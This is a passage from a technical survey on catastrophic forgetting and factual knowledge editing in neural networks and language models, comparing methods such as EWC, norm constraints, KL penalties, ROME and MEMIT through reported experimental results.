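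These assumptions limit how quickly any log-probability can change as the parameters move. A Taylor expansion bounds the change on an old example by the length of the step, which is η times the length of the new gradient. That gradient depends on the gap between the predicted and target probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating such gaps to KL divergence, limits the gap to at most a constant times √L. The bound's leading term is about six times as large for a new answer with probability 0.02 as for one with probability 0.9.

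Prashant and colleagues therefore set the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, which makes the leading term the same at every step. They report that this schedule reduced forgetting by 93% on average in experiments with two language models and matched ordinary fine-tuning's performance on new tasks.

The bound only partly explains that result, and it is not claimed to be tight. When the probability of the right answer falls from 0.02 to 0.0004, the loss doubles, but the gap between prediction and target grows only from 0.98 to just under 1. The bound therefore overstates how much extra damage very surprising examples can do. The bound also accumulates over training. With the adaptive schedule, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with a fixed learning rate each step adds less as the loss on the new examples approaches zero.

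The bound also does not depend on how much the old and new inputs overlap, so it is the same for a harmless step and a damaging step of equal size. In the two-parameter example, plain fine-tuning moves along (1, 1) at any learning rate, so every schedule that trains to convergence ends at the same point, with the old loss up by 50.5. If an adaptive schedule reduces forgetting in a language model without reducing new learning, the benefit must come from something the linear example lacks, such as the network's nonlinearity, the order of the batches or the choice of when to stop.

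## Controlled experiments on small networks

### Eight new examples

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on eight trivial completions. One was "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and another was "56" after "Seven times eight is". In 60 training steps, the loss on these answers fell to about 0.00001. Meanwhile the loss on four unrelated sentences, on subjects such as the Roman Empire and photosynthesis, rose by 13.0 nats per token from about 2.8. (A nat is the unit of any loss that uses natural logarithms, as all the losses above do.)

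A loss of 2.8 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of 6%, and a loss of 15.8 means a probability of about one in seven million. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a loss of only 11.9, so the fine-tuned model predicted ordinary English worse than random guessing would. Learning new facts probably contributed little to the increase in loss, since even a small model could likely give most of the eight answers before fine-tuning.

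Small experiments like this one are good at establishing causes. Chavan and colleagues repeated the run with the same model, examples and number of steps, and changed only which movements of the weights they allowed, so any large difference in damage must come from that change. But four sentences test very little of what a language model could do before fine-tuning. An experimenter can test all the earlier data when they are a set of digit images, but a language model's earlier data are effectively unbounded, so any probe can miss some of the damage. Larger models, or runs that stop at a more normal loss, may also behave differently.

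To decide which movements to allow, Chavan and colleagues split each weight matrix W into separate channels, using the singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel i takes the part of the input that lies along direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along direction uᵢ. They protected the 99% of channels with the largest σᵢ, on the assumption that the strongest channels carry most of the model's existing abilities. If ΔW is a proposed change, and the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions, the allowed part of the change is

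(I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this leaves ten input and ten output directions free, so the change has 100 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Finding the directions takes no earlier data, only the weights themselves.

Chavan and colleagues tried applying this projection to the gradient alone, to the step applied to the weights, or to both the gradient and the cumulative change since θ0. All the runs learned the eight examples equally well.

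| What they projected | Rise in loss on the four sentences | Share of the weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The applied step | 0.13 | 0% |
| The gradient and the cumulative change | 3.28 | 0% |

Projecting the gradient leaves so much change in the protected directions because the experiments used the Adam optimiser. In plain gradient descent, the step is a multiple of the gradient, so projecting the gradient also projects the step. Adam instead divides each parameter's average gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size. Suppose a network has two parameters, with a free direction of (2, 1) and a protected direction of (1, −2). A projected gradient might be (0.2, 0.1), which lies along the free direction. On the first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both parameters equally, along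 (1, 1). A tenth of that step's squared length lies along the protected direction. With millions of parameters and very few free directions, the share in protected directions can be far larger.

Chavan and colleagues attribute the poor result from projecting the cumulative change to badly scaled steps. When Adam receives only the projected gradient, it divides by smaller numbers, so the steps in the free directions are larger than they would be with the full gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because projecting the gradient alone gives Adam the same kind of input and removes nothing afterwards, yet it did less damage. The share of change in protected directions doesn't predict the damage either, since the run with a 69% share did better than one with none of its change in those directions. The experiment shows that confining the update can prevent nearly all of the measured damage,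 but it doesn't fully explain why some ways of confining it work better than others.

Parameter-distance and KL penalties usually enter training through the gradient, so Adam rescales them too. This doesn't change which parameters minimise the penalised loss, but a run of 60 steps may stop well short of them. A norm constraint avoids this problem because the program enforces it on the parameters after Adam updates them.

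### The original EWC experiments

Most earlier controlled experiments used MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In 2016, Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned it into a series of tasks by shuffling the pixels. Within a task, every image was shuffled in the same random way, but each task used a different shuffle, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units each learned three of these tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the training data for each.

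With plain training, accuracy on the first task fell steeply as the network learned the second. A uniform L2 penalty preserved much more of that accuracy, but it constrained all the weights so strongly that the network couldn't learn the second task well. With EWC, the network learned each new task and remained accurate on the old ones.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tried longer sequences of tasks, comparing EWC with plain training plus dropout, which switches off random units during training. They gave the dropout baseline an advantage by using data from earlier tasks to measure its error on every task so far and returning to the parameters that did best. It still performed poorly as tasks were added, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

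"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compared the Fisher information of pairs of tasks to measure how much they depended on the same weights. When two tasks differed only in a shuffled 8 by 8 square of pixels at the centre of the image, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. With a 26 by 26 square, which covers nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) thus succeeded on tasks where the network had plenty of capacity to use separate weights for old and new learning.

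In a harder test, a single network learned ten Atari video games by trial and error. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games but didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each. It also had help that fine-tuning rarely offers, because it returned to each game repeatedly, had a few separate parameters for each game, and replayed recent experience.

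To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise that mostly affected weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly over all weights, so the Fisher information does identify important weights. They then confined the noise to directions that, by the Fisher estimate, shouldn't change the outputs at all, but it did as much harm as the low-Fisher noise. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some parameters, and suggested this as its chief limitation. This fits the theory above, in which the Fisher information describes only small movements around θ0.

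### Easy tests and hard tests

The success on shuffled digits depended heavily on the choice of task. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, called shuffled digits an unrealistic best case. They look unlike anything the network has seen, so its first predictions on the new task are uncertain. In practice, new inputs often resemble old ones, and the first predictions are confident but wrong. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measures this uncertainty with entropy, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and 2.3 for one spread evenly over ten digits. The average entropy on the second task was 0.45 with shuffled pixels and 0.003 with Split MNIST, in which the tasks are different pairs of ordinary digits.

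Loke and colleagues tested EWC on both shuffled and rotated digits. Rotated digits resemble one another across tasks, which partly answers the objection that shuffled tasks are too dissimilar, but every task still uses the same ten labels.

Results depended heavily on whether the network was told which task an image came from. The five tasks in Split MNIST are to tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9. In the easiest version, each pair has its own output layer and the tester tells the network which pair an image comes from. In a harder version, all tasks share two outputs, one for the first digit of a pair and one for the second. In the hardest, a single layer has ten outputs and the network has to choose among all the digits. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, compared methods on all three versions, using the same network and ten runs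 for each result.

| Method | Separate outputs | Two shared outputs | Ten shared outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.5% | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| EWC | 97.7% | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| Uniform L2 penalty | 98.2% | 66.0% | 22.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.0% | 24.2% |
| Replay of about 1,100 images | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

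An accuracy of 20% in the last column means the network gets only the latest two digits right. Farquhar and Gal also found that every method looked good with separate outputs, but that EWC kept only the most recent task with a shared layer. The replay in the table needed no more storage than the extra numbers a later version of EWC keeps. Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting, which uses only the new images, did little better than EWC in the hardest version of the experiment.

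The uniform L2 penalty beat EWC in all three versions, contrary to the 2016 result. Hsu and colleagues point out that earlier work had tried L2 only on shuffled digits and only on three tasks. They also found that EWC's accuracy depended strongly on λ, and that training with no penalty did about as well as EWC when they replaced Adam with an older optimiser, Adagrad. Some of EWC's apparent advantage in other comparisons may therefore come from weak baselines. Fisher weights weren't enough to protect old labels from new ones here, though these results don't show that the weights are useless.

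### Distance in parameters and distance in outputs

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues tested how well parameter distance reflects changes in a network's outputs. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and saved copies of it during training. For pairs of copies, they compared the L2 distance between the parameters with the average distance between the output probabilities on the same images. The pairs included copies one training step apart, copies from successive passes through the data, and later copies paired with the starting network.

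Early in training, moving the parameters a given distance changed the outputs much more than it did later. The ratio of output change to parameter movement stabilized only after about 60 passes, when accuracy on new images had stopped improving. For most of training, individual passes that moved the parameters further tended to change the outputs less. Distance from the starting point tracked output change more closely, though that relation also shifted during training.

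In a separate test, three networks with different random starting parameters began with almost the same outputs, and those outputs changed in nearly the same way at first, even as the networks' parameters moved further apart. Parameter distance is therefore a poor way to compare unrelated networks. It is more useful in fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network, where the ratio has usually settled. But the ratio may not stay settled on new data, and a λ that works for one base model may protect the outputs of another much less.

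Benjamin and colleagues also used output distance as a penalty. They trained a network on eight shuffled-digit tasks in turn, storing 1,024 earlier images and the network's original outputs on them. Penalising changes in those outputs preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or training on the same stored images with their correct labels. Training on the stored images may have done worse because the network overfitted to so few. The output penalty did not beat synaptic intelligence, a parameter-distance penalty that weights each parameter by its contribution to lowering the loss on the old task. Benjamin and colleagues tuned λ for their own penalty but took the settings for EWC and synaptic intelligence from the original papers, so the comparison with EWC is weaker evidence for their penalty than the comparison with retraining on the stored images.

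Dhawan and colleagues later penalised an estimate of output distance without storing any images. Their method keeps the mean and covariance of the earlier inputs, along with how often each hidden unit was active. It reached 99.6% on Split MNIST and 96.4% on shuffled digits, compared with 63.1% and 84.0% for EWC. Tuning or set-up may account for part of the gap, since Hsu and colleagues got 97.7% from EWC on the easiest version of Split MNIST. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes of photographs, the method scored 72% to 74%, depending on how it measured the distance, and EWC scored 71.6%.

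### The low-rank account of forgetting

Hidekel and Raviv look for the few directions in the space of old outputs that account for most of the forgetting. They list the ten outputs for each of 50 old images, giving 500 numbers. A direction is a pattern of joint change in these numbers, such as lowering the score for "0" on every image. They compute which patterns respond most strongly to small parameter changes, and call the span of the top few the vulnerable subspace.

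In the real runs, a single direction carried 78% of the squared change in old outputs, and four directions carried 90%. When Hidekel and Raviv replaced the real errors on the new task with random errors of the same overall size, and kept the rest of their formula the same, it took 217 directions to reach 90%. The concentration in a few directions therefore depends on the particular relation between the old and new tasks, not only on the network's structure.

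Their spectral penalty penalizes the squared change along the vulnerable directions and ignores change along the others. They compared it with other methods on Split MNIST with ten shared outputs, the version on which EWC had failed in 2018. The drift figures below are for ten vulnerable directions, measured after all five tasks.

| Method | Drift in vulnerable directions | Drift elsewhere | Final accuracy | Forgetting (average drop in accuracy) |
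|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 305.1 | 142.8 | 19.7% | 99.6 points |
| EWC | 262.5 | 92.9 | 19.8% | 99.5 points |
| Learning without Forgetting | 161.4 | 124.4 | 80.3% | 23.9 points |
| Spectral penalty | 2.0 | 146.7 | 77.9% | 11.3 points |

Learning without Forgetting did far better here than in Hsu and colleagues' comparison, where it scored 24.2%. The most likely reason is that Hidekel and Raviv applied its KL penalty to 50 stored images from old tasks, whereas the earlier version used only the new images. The networks and training also differed, but the improvement is consistent with the two-parameter model, in which a KL penalty also did much worse when applied to the wrong input.

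The spectral penalty nearly eliminated drift in the vulnerable directions, and the network forgot less than with Learning without Forgetting. Its final accuracy was still slightly lower because it learned the tasks less well on average. Adding four fifths of the forgetting to the final accuracy (the last two columns) gives the average accuracy just after each task, since final accuracy averages over five tasks and only the first four can have lost anything. This is about 99% for Learning without Forgetting and 87% for the spectral penalty.

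The results also depend on the settings. With 50 protected directions instead of ten, the spectral penalty reached 84.6% using the same 50 stored images. With 200 stored images, Learning without Forgetting overtook it, 92.4% to 88.3%.

EWC's failure is more surprising, because it put its heaviest penalties on nearly the right parameters. Hidekel and Raviv ranked the parameters by Fisher information and by their effect on the vulnerable directions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. But when the network learned one new task, EWC roughly halved the squared change in all directions, including the vulnerable ones, where it fell from 177,000 to 85,000. The spectral penalty reduced the squared change in the vulnerable directions to 25. Like any diagonal penalty, EWC ignores interactions between parameters, so it can't single out those directions.

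In a two-task version, the network first learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. After training with EWC, it labelled 98.7% of the old digits as new ones. But when Hidekel and Raviv let it choose only among the old labels, it got 84.4% right, compared with 29.8% after training with no penalty. So EWC had preserved much of the network's ability to tell the old digits apart, but the scores for the new labels had risen above those for the old ones. With separate outputs for each task, new labels can't displace old ones, and EWC reached 98.4% on Split MNIST.

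The version with a shared output layer is closer to a language model, which uses one output layer for all its tasks, but it probably exaggerates forgetting. The new digit images never have old labels, so training keeps lowering the old labels' scores, whereas new text usually reuses most of the common words in the old text.

The account fits convolutional networks less well. On CIFAR-10 with shared outputs, accuracy was 32.0% with the spectral penalty, 29.0% with Learning without Forgetting and 18.7% with EWC, compared with 17.5% with no penalty. The spectral penalty reduced drift in the vulnerable directions only from 146.6 to 30.8, and EWC increased it to 425.4. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weaker protection to the rotation of these directions as the network learned new tasks, which averaged 34°, compared with 26° on Split MNIST. A penalty that keeps using the directions computed after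 the old task gradually protects the wrong ones.

The eight-example test changed the network's internal features and used log-probabilities over a large vocabulary. Hidekel and Raviv's formula is only approximate under those conditions, so the low-rank account doesn't yet explain the test's result.

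## Experiments that change a few facts in a language model

Correcting a fact in a language model contradicts an old answer, whereas in the digit experiments the old answers stay correct while the network learns new tasks. The contradiction makes a correction harder to learn without side effects. A correction is also easier to score, because the experimenter knows exactly which facts should change. Experiments that change a few facts are therefore the most direct test of small-data updates.

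### Thirty-two facts in BERT

Zhu and colleagues built their main test from T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts such as the dancer Natalie Lowe's birthplace, Sydney. The training examples are Wikipedia sentences with the answer blanked out, with an average of about 38 per fact. The test question for each fact is a short template worded differently from the training sentences. To create a correction, they replaced the answer with another of the same kind, such as London instead of Sydney, in every sentence about that fact. BERT-Base initially got 28.9% of the facts right, and fine-tuning on the original facts raised this to 50.5%. They then tried to change 32 facts.

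Limiting the rise in the old loss directly would have meant running the model on more than a million sentences after every step. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that the loss is continuous, so it can't change much while the parameters stay close to θ0, and they used a norm constraint instead:

minimise the average loss on the changed facts, subject to ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ δ

Continuity guarantees that some δ is small enough but doesn't determine its value, and a short step in the wrong direction can still do damage, as in the two-parameter model.

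They solved this problem with projected gradient descent, which enforces the limit after each Adam update. They tried L2 and L∞ limits and chose L∞ because its results were consistently more stable. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that an L2 limit shrinks every parameter's change and so undoes some of what the model has just learned, whereas an L∞ limit clips only the parameters that have moved furthest.

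BERT-Base is a stack of twelve blocks of layers, and the best results came from training only one of them. These are the results for the last block:

| Training on 32 changed facts | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| L∞ limit | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| L∞ limit, with unchanged facts in every batch | 74.3% | 46.5% |

Without a limit, the model forgot almost all the other facts, even though only one of its twelve blocks changed. The L∞ limit prevented most of this forgetting and lowered accuracy on the changed facts by less than five points. But accuracy on the other facts still fell by about seven points from 50.5%. Across all 34,007 of them, that is a net loss of roughly 2,400 correct answers, compared with 25 successful corrections.

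Zhu and colleagues chose δ to maximise the average of the two accuracies, which gives the 32 changed facts as much weight as all the others together. An operator who cares more about the old facts would choose a smaller δ. They also report results for several limits on the first block of the original BERT-Base, before any fine-tuning on T-REx, which show the learning–retention trade-off:

| L∞ limit δ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
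|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 0.3% |

Raising δ from 0.001 to 0.002 gains 42 points on the changed facts and loses about four on the others. Removing the limit of 0.004 gains less than four points on the changed facts and loses more than seventeen on the others. Most of the damage from unconstrained training therefore comes with almost no extra learning. But to find the useful range of δ, a developer has to test the model on old facts, so the method still needs some earlier data or a substitute for it.

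Zhu and colleagues also tried weighting the distance by Fisher information, which they estimated in batches of 128 examples. This did no better than the L∞ distance, but the result is weak evidence against Fisher weights because they may have averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them. Gradients of opposite sign would then have cancelled, and important parameters could have looked unimportant.

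The design of the network also mattered. ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every block, had its accuracy on the other facts fall from 48.0% to 25.6% even with the best limit. A third model, Facts as Experts, looks up facts in an explicit table. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the table, the model got just 46.9% of the changed facts right, because its weights still biased it toward many of the old answers. Fine-tuning the weights that connect the table to the predictions raised this to 75.0% but lowered accuracy on the other facts by three percentage points.

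### Adding unchanged facts to the batches

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting by training on batches with equal numbers of changed and unchanged facts. In preliminary tests without a norm constraint, the model still forgot. With the constraint and 32 changed facts, the mixed batches traded accuracy on one group of facts for accuracy on the other without clearly improving the trade-off, as the first table shows.

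Changing 512 facts did far more damage:

| Block trained, with L∞ limit | Changed facts only (changed / other) | Mixed batches (changed / other) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72.9% / 21.1% | 73.3% / 18.5% |
| Sixth | 71.1% / 16.2% | 76.0% / 8.7% |
| Last | 69.9% / 14.7% | 70.6% / 15.3% |

Zhu and colleagues think a single block has too little capacity for so many changes. The model lost more right answers in total than with 32 facts, but fewer per correction. For the first block, it lost about 26 for each correction it learned, compared with 97 in the 32-fact experiment.

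Mixed batches failed to help because they still overrepresented the changed facts. Training went through the changed examples ten times but used only about a tenth of the unchanged ones. Zhu and colleagues also tried drawing batches at random from the whole updated dataset, as ordinary retraining does. The model then learned only about 50% of the changed facts, roughly its accuracy on facts in general. With 512 changed facts, only about 1% of the training sentences contain a correction. To make more corrections succeed, a developer has to give them extra weight, which causes some of the forgetting.

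### Constraining the outputs instead

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, argued that a limit on parameter distance does not account for how the parameters determine the outputs. In a highly nonlinear network, a very small parameter change may alter the answers to many questions. They also wanted the model's other predictions to stay the same, even wrong ones, because a company may already have tested and analysed how its deployed model behaves.

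Their method, KnowledgeEditor, trains a second network to predict the edit. This editor reads the question, the old answer and the desired answer. It also receives the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, rescales it and adds an offset to produce a change for each weight matrix. De Cao and colleagues train the editor on many example corrections to solve

minimise the loss on the desired answer, subject to Σ KL(base ‖ edited) ≤ m

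where the sum runs over other inputs from the same dataset. This is a forward KL constraint, and m is its margin. Text answers have too many possible values for an exact sum, so they compute the divergence over a short list of likely answers. They start with a loose margin and multiply it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of corrections. This continues until m reaches a small final value, 0.001 for fact checking and 0.00001 for question answering.

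De Cao and colleagues tested single corrections in two models, a BERT-Base that labels claims true or false and a BART-Base that answers questions. Success is the share of corrections that take effect, and retention is the share of other predictions that stay the same. The paraphrase score is the share of questions reworded by machine translation that get the new answer.

| Method | Fact checking: success / retention / paraphrases | Question answering: success / retention / paraphrases |
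|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 / 87.0 / 95.6 | 100 / 67.6 / 97.8 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 / 99.4 / 42.2 | 98.7 / 91.4 / 89.9 |
| L∞ limit, all layers | 100 / 94.1 / 83.3 | 80.7 / 95.6 / 76.4 |
| L∞ limit, first layer | 100 / 99.4 / 40.3 | 81.4 / 92.9 / 72.6 |
| Editor with L2 constraint | 99.1 / 45.1 / 99.0 | 99.1 / 46.7 / 97.2 |
| Editor with KL constraint | 98.8 / 98.1 / 82.7 | 94.7 / 98.7 / 86.5 |
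| Editor with KL constraint, trained on paraphrases | 98.5 / 98.6 / 95.3 | 94.1 / 98.6 / 91.2 |

The two editors without paraphrase training give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their constraint. With the L2 constraint, a single correction changed more than half of all other fact-checking predictions and reduced the model's accuracy from 77% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An editor trained to flip answers with the smallest possible parameter change may learn to move the parameters in the directions that affect outputs most, which could affect every claim at once. But De Cao and colleagues don't report how tight the L2 limit was, and a tight enough limit would have preserved the old predictions and prevented more of the corrections.

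The comparison with Zhu and colleagues' L∞ method is harder to interpret, because the editor's advantage can't all come from using KL divergence instead of parameter distance. The editor needs training in advance, which took about a day on four graphics cards for fact checking and three days for question answering, while constrained fine-tuning needs only the correction. The editor's KL constraint also uses inputs from the dataset later used to test retention. The editor also has tens of millions of parameters and learns from thousands of practice corrections how to turn a gradient into an edit.

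The L∞ baseline may also have been too tightly constrained. De Cao and colleagues tried limits (δ) up to 0.001 and chose the one that maximised the sum of success and retention. For the first layer in question answering, this sum was 174 with the limit and 190 without it, so a looser limit should have done better. Zhu and colleagues had needed limits of 0.002 to 0.004 to change most of their facts in BERT.

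High retention also doesn't mean the answers are right. The question-answering model was correct only 22% of the time before editing, so most of the predictions the editor preserved were wrong.

### KL penalties before and during an edit

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) had already used a forward KL term, but applied it while training the base model. At each training step, the method makes a trial edit of up to ten gradient steps. It then adds two terms to the usual loss, one that penalizes failed edits and one that penalizes KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. The method differentiates through the trial edit, so training finds parameters that later edits can change with less damage.

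An experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs gave one image a random new label and measured how much the error rate on the test set changed. Each figure is an average over 1,000 separate edits.

| Training and editing method | Change in error rate after one edit | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, plain editing | 1.77 points | 100% |
| Ordinary training, editing with EWC | 1.24 points | 98.1% |
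| Training for editability | 0.86 points | 100% |
| Training for editability, KL weight ten times larger | 0.65 points | 100% |

All four rows edit the same part of the network with the same optimiser, RMSProp. EWC reduced the damage by 30%, so Fisher weights can help even when the new data are a single image. Training for editability helped more and left the error rate before editing almost unchanged at 6.3%. With the larger KL weight, that error rate rose to 7.2%, an increase greater than the extra damage prevented on any one edit. A developer who receives a finished model can use editability training only by training the model further before editing.

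Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, left the base model unchanged and trained small editing networks, as De Cao and colleagues had done. Their method, MEND, relies on the fact that a weight matrix's gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the editing network handles 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Its training loss is

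0.1 · (loss on a reworded version of the correction) + KL(base ‖ edited) on an unrelated input

Mitchell and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in ordinary fine-tuning, which gives more direct evidence of how well such penalties work. One baseline fine-tuned the model on a single correction until the new answer became the most likely one, for at most 100 steps. The other added the forward KL term, computed on text like the model's original training data. In the generation task, the correction was an arbitrary ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They measured success as average accuracy on the passage and on shortened versions of it, and damage as the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token.

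| Model | Success: plain / with KL penalty | Rise in perplexity: plain / with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 29% / 17% | 0.938 / 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 55% / 40% | 0.195 / 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 80% / 36% | 0.125 / 0.109 |

The penalty removed 87% of the damage in GPT-Neo and 94% in distilGPT-2, but it also prevented some new learning. In GPT-J, it prevented more than half of the successes and removed only 13% of the damage. The penalty uses other inputs, so it doesn't pull directly towards the old continuation, and the failures must come from conflicts between inputs or from runs that reached the 100-step limit too early. Mitchell and colleagues report only one result per model, not a range of penalty strengths, so a weaker penalty might have given a better trade-off. MEND did better on GPT-J than either baseline, with 88% success and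 a perplexity increase of 0.031.

### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

Testing an edited model on random unrelated questions can miss most of the damage from the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found that plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one fact lowered its question-answering accuracy on an unrelated fact only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The paper therefore introduced CounterFact, a harder test that also includes prompts about similar subjects. For example, if an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the test checks whether the model now also assigns other physicists to medicine.

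For the new fact and its paraphrases, the score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring facts, the old answer is still correct, so the score is the share of prompts on which the old answer remains more probable.

| Model and method | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
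| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with L∞ limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with L∞ limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J also gave the new answer to almost all the neighbouring questions. The L∞ limit prevented nearly all of these errors, but the model then still gave the old answer to about half of the paraphrases. A test with only the training sentence and the neighbouring questions would have shown almost no drawback to the limit.

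The limit hurt performance on paraphrases less in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the model still produced 77.8% of the changed facts when the wording changed. A likely reason is that they trained on many sentences per fact, while the CounterFact baselines fine-tune on a single statement. Under a tight limit, the parameters can move just far enough to change the answer to that exact wording. Training on varied sentences makes the change generalise to other wordings.

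ROME (rank-one model editing), the paper's own method, uses information about earlier inputs instead of a limit on distance. It treats one weight matrix W as a memory that turns an input k, representing a subject, into an output v, representing what the model recalls about it. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), it makes the change that fits the pair exactly while least disturbing the matrix's outputs on Wikipedia text:

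new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia inputs, and Λ is a vector that makes the fit exact. In the two-parameter model, this formula gives the movement (0.02, 1.98), the exact fit that least disturbs the earlier data. To find v\*, ROME also uses a reverse KL penalty on prompts such as "Pierre Curie is a", to keep the rest of the model's description of the subject intact.

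Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely between studies. In Zhu and colleagues' test, fine-tuning the last block left the model with 1% accuracy on the other facts. In De Cao and colleagues' fact-checking test, fine-tuning only the first layer preserved 99% of predictions. Mitchell and colleagues tested question answering with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and found that fine-tuning succeeded on 87% of edits, against 89% for MEND, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The stopping rule probably explains part of the difference, since both De Cao's and Mitchell's teams stopped fine-tuning as soon as the answer changed. The choice of layers and test questions matters too. A poor score for one version of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning in general is a bad way to edit facts.

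### Thousands of edits in sequence

A deployed model may need many corrections over time. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, three successors to ROME. They describe these methods as an unusual kind of fine-tuning. Gradient descent first finds the target output v\* for each fact, and a formula then fits the weight matrix to the targets.

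The norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) kept growing. In Llama-3-8B, it rose to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, while the other matrices didn't change. A matrix whose norm has grown tenfold must have moved from its starting point by at least nine times its original norm.

A transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers to make a prediction, so layers whose weights have grown produce larger outputs and dominate the sum. Before editing, the eighth layer's output accounted for about 1% of the total norm of all the outputs. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, it accounted for almost 40%, and the edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that the edits therefore succeed by overriding the rest of the model, including computations used for other tasks.

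To test this, they added a squared L2 penalty on the distance from the original matrix to MEMIT's objective. They also tried stopping the search for each target output as soon as the new answer became the most probable. Without early stopping, MEMIT gave the new answers an average probability of 0.77 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.49 for facts the model already knew. The scores after 10,000 edits, measured as in CounterFact, were:

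| Method on Llama-3-8B | New facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With L2 penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| With both | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

Each score compares two answers, so guessing would give about 50%, and MEMIT's results are near that level. Here the L2 penalty improved new learning as well as retention. In a long sequence, later edits can destroy earlier ones, so a penalty that limits damage to old knowledge also preserves the earlier corrections. With the penalty alone, Llama-3-8B still generated highly repetitive text, but adding early stopping largely fixed this.

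The penalty didn't help every method. With EMMET on Llama-2-7B, a weak penalty left the success rate for new facts almost unchanged but lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 58.1% to 54.4%. A stronger penalty lowered all the editing scores without improving performance on other tasks. AlphaEdit already includes a norm term, but its matrices still grew. Gupta and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why MEMIT benefits more.

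They report that MEMIT with both changes, which they call ENCORE, keeps the original model's performance on six general tasks through 10,000 edits. But they used only 100 questions per task, too few to detect a loss of a few points on any one task. GPT-2 XL also scored lower on neighbouring facts, with 60.0% after editing with ENCORE compared with 78.1% for the unedited model in the ROME experiments.

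### Which inputs the editor protects

MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually protect a layer's outputs on Wikipedia text, as ROME does. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Moir* that this leaves other abilities unprotected. As edits accumulated, the models' general knowledge scores stayed close to their original values, but their ability to write code and solve maths problems collapsed.

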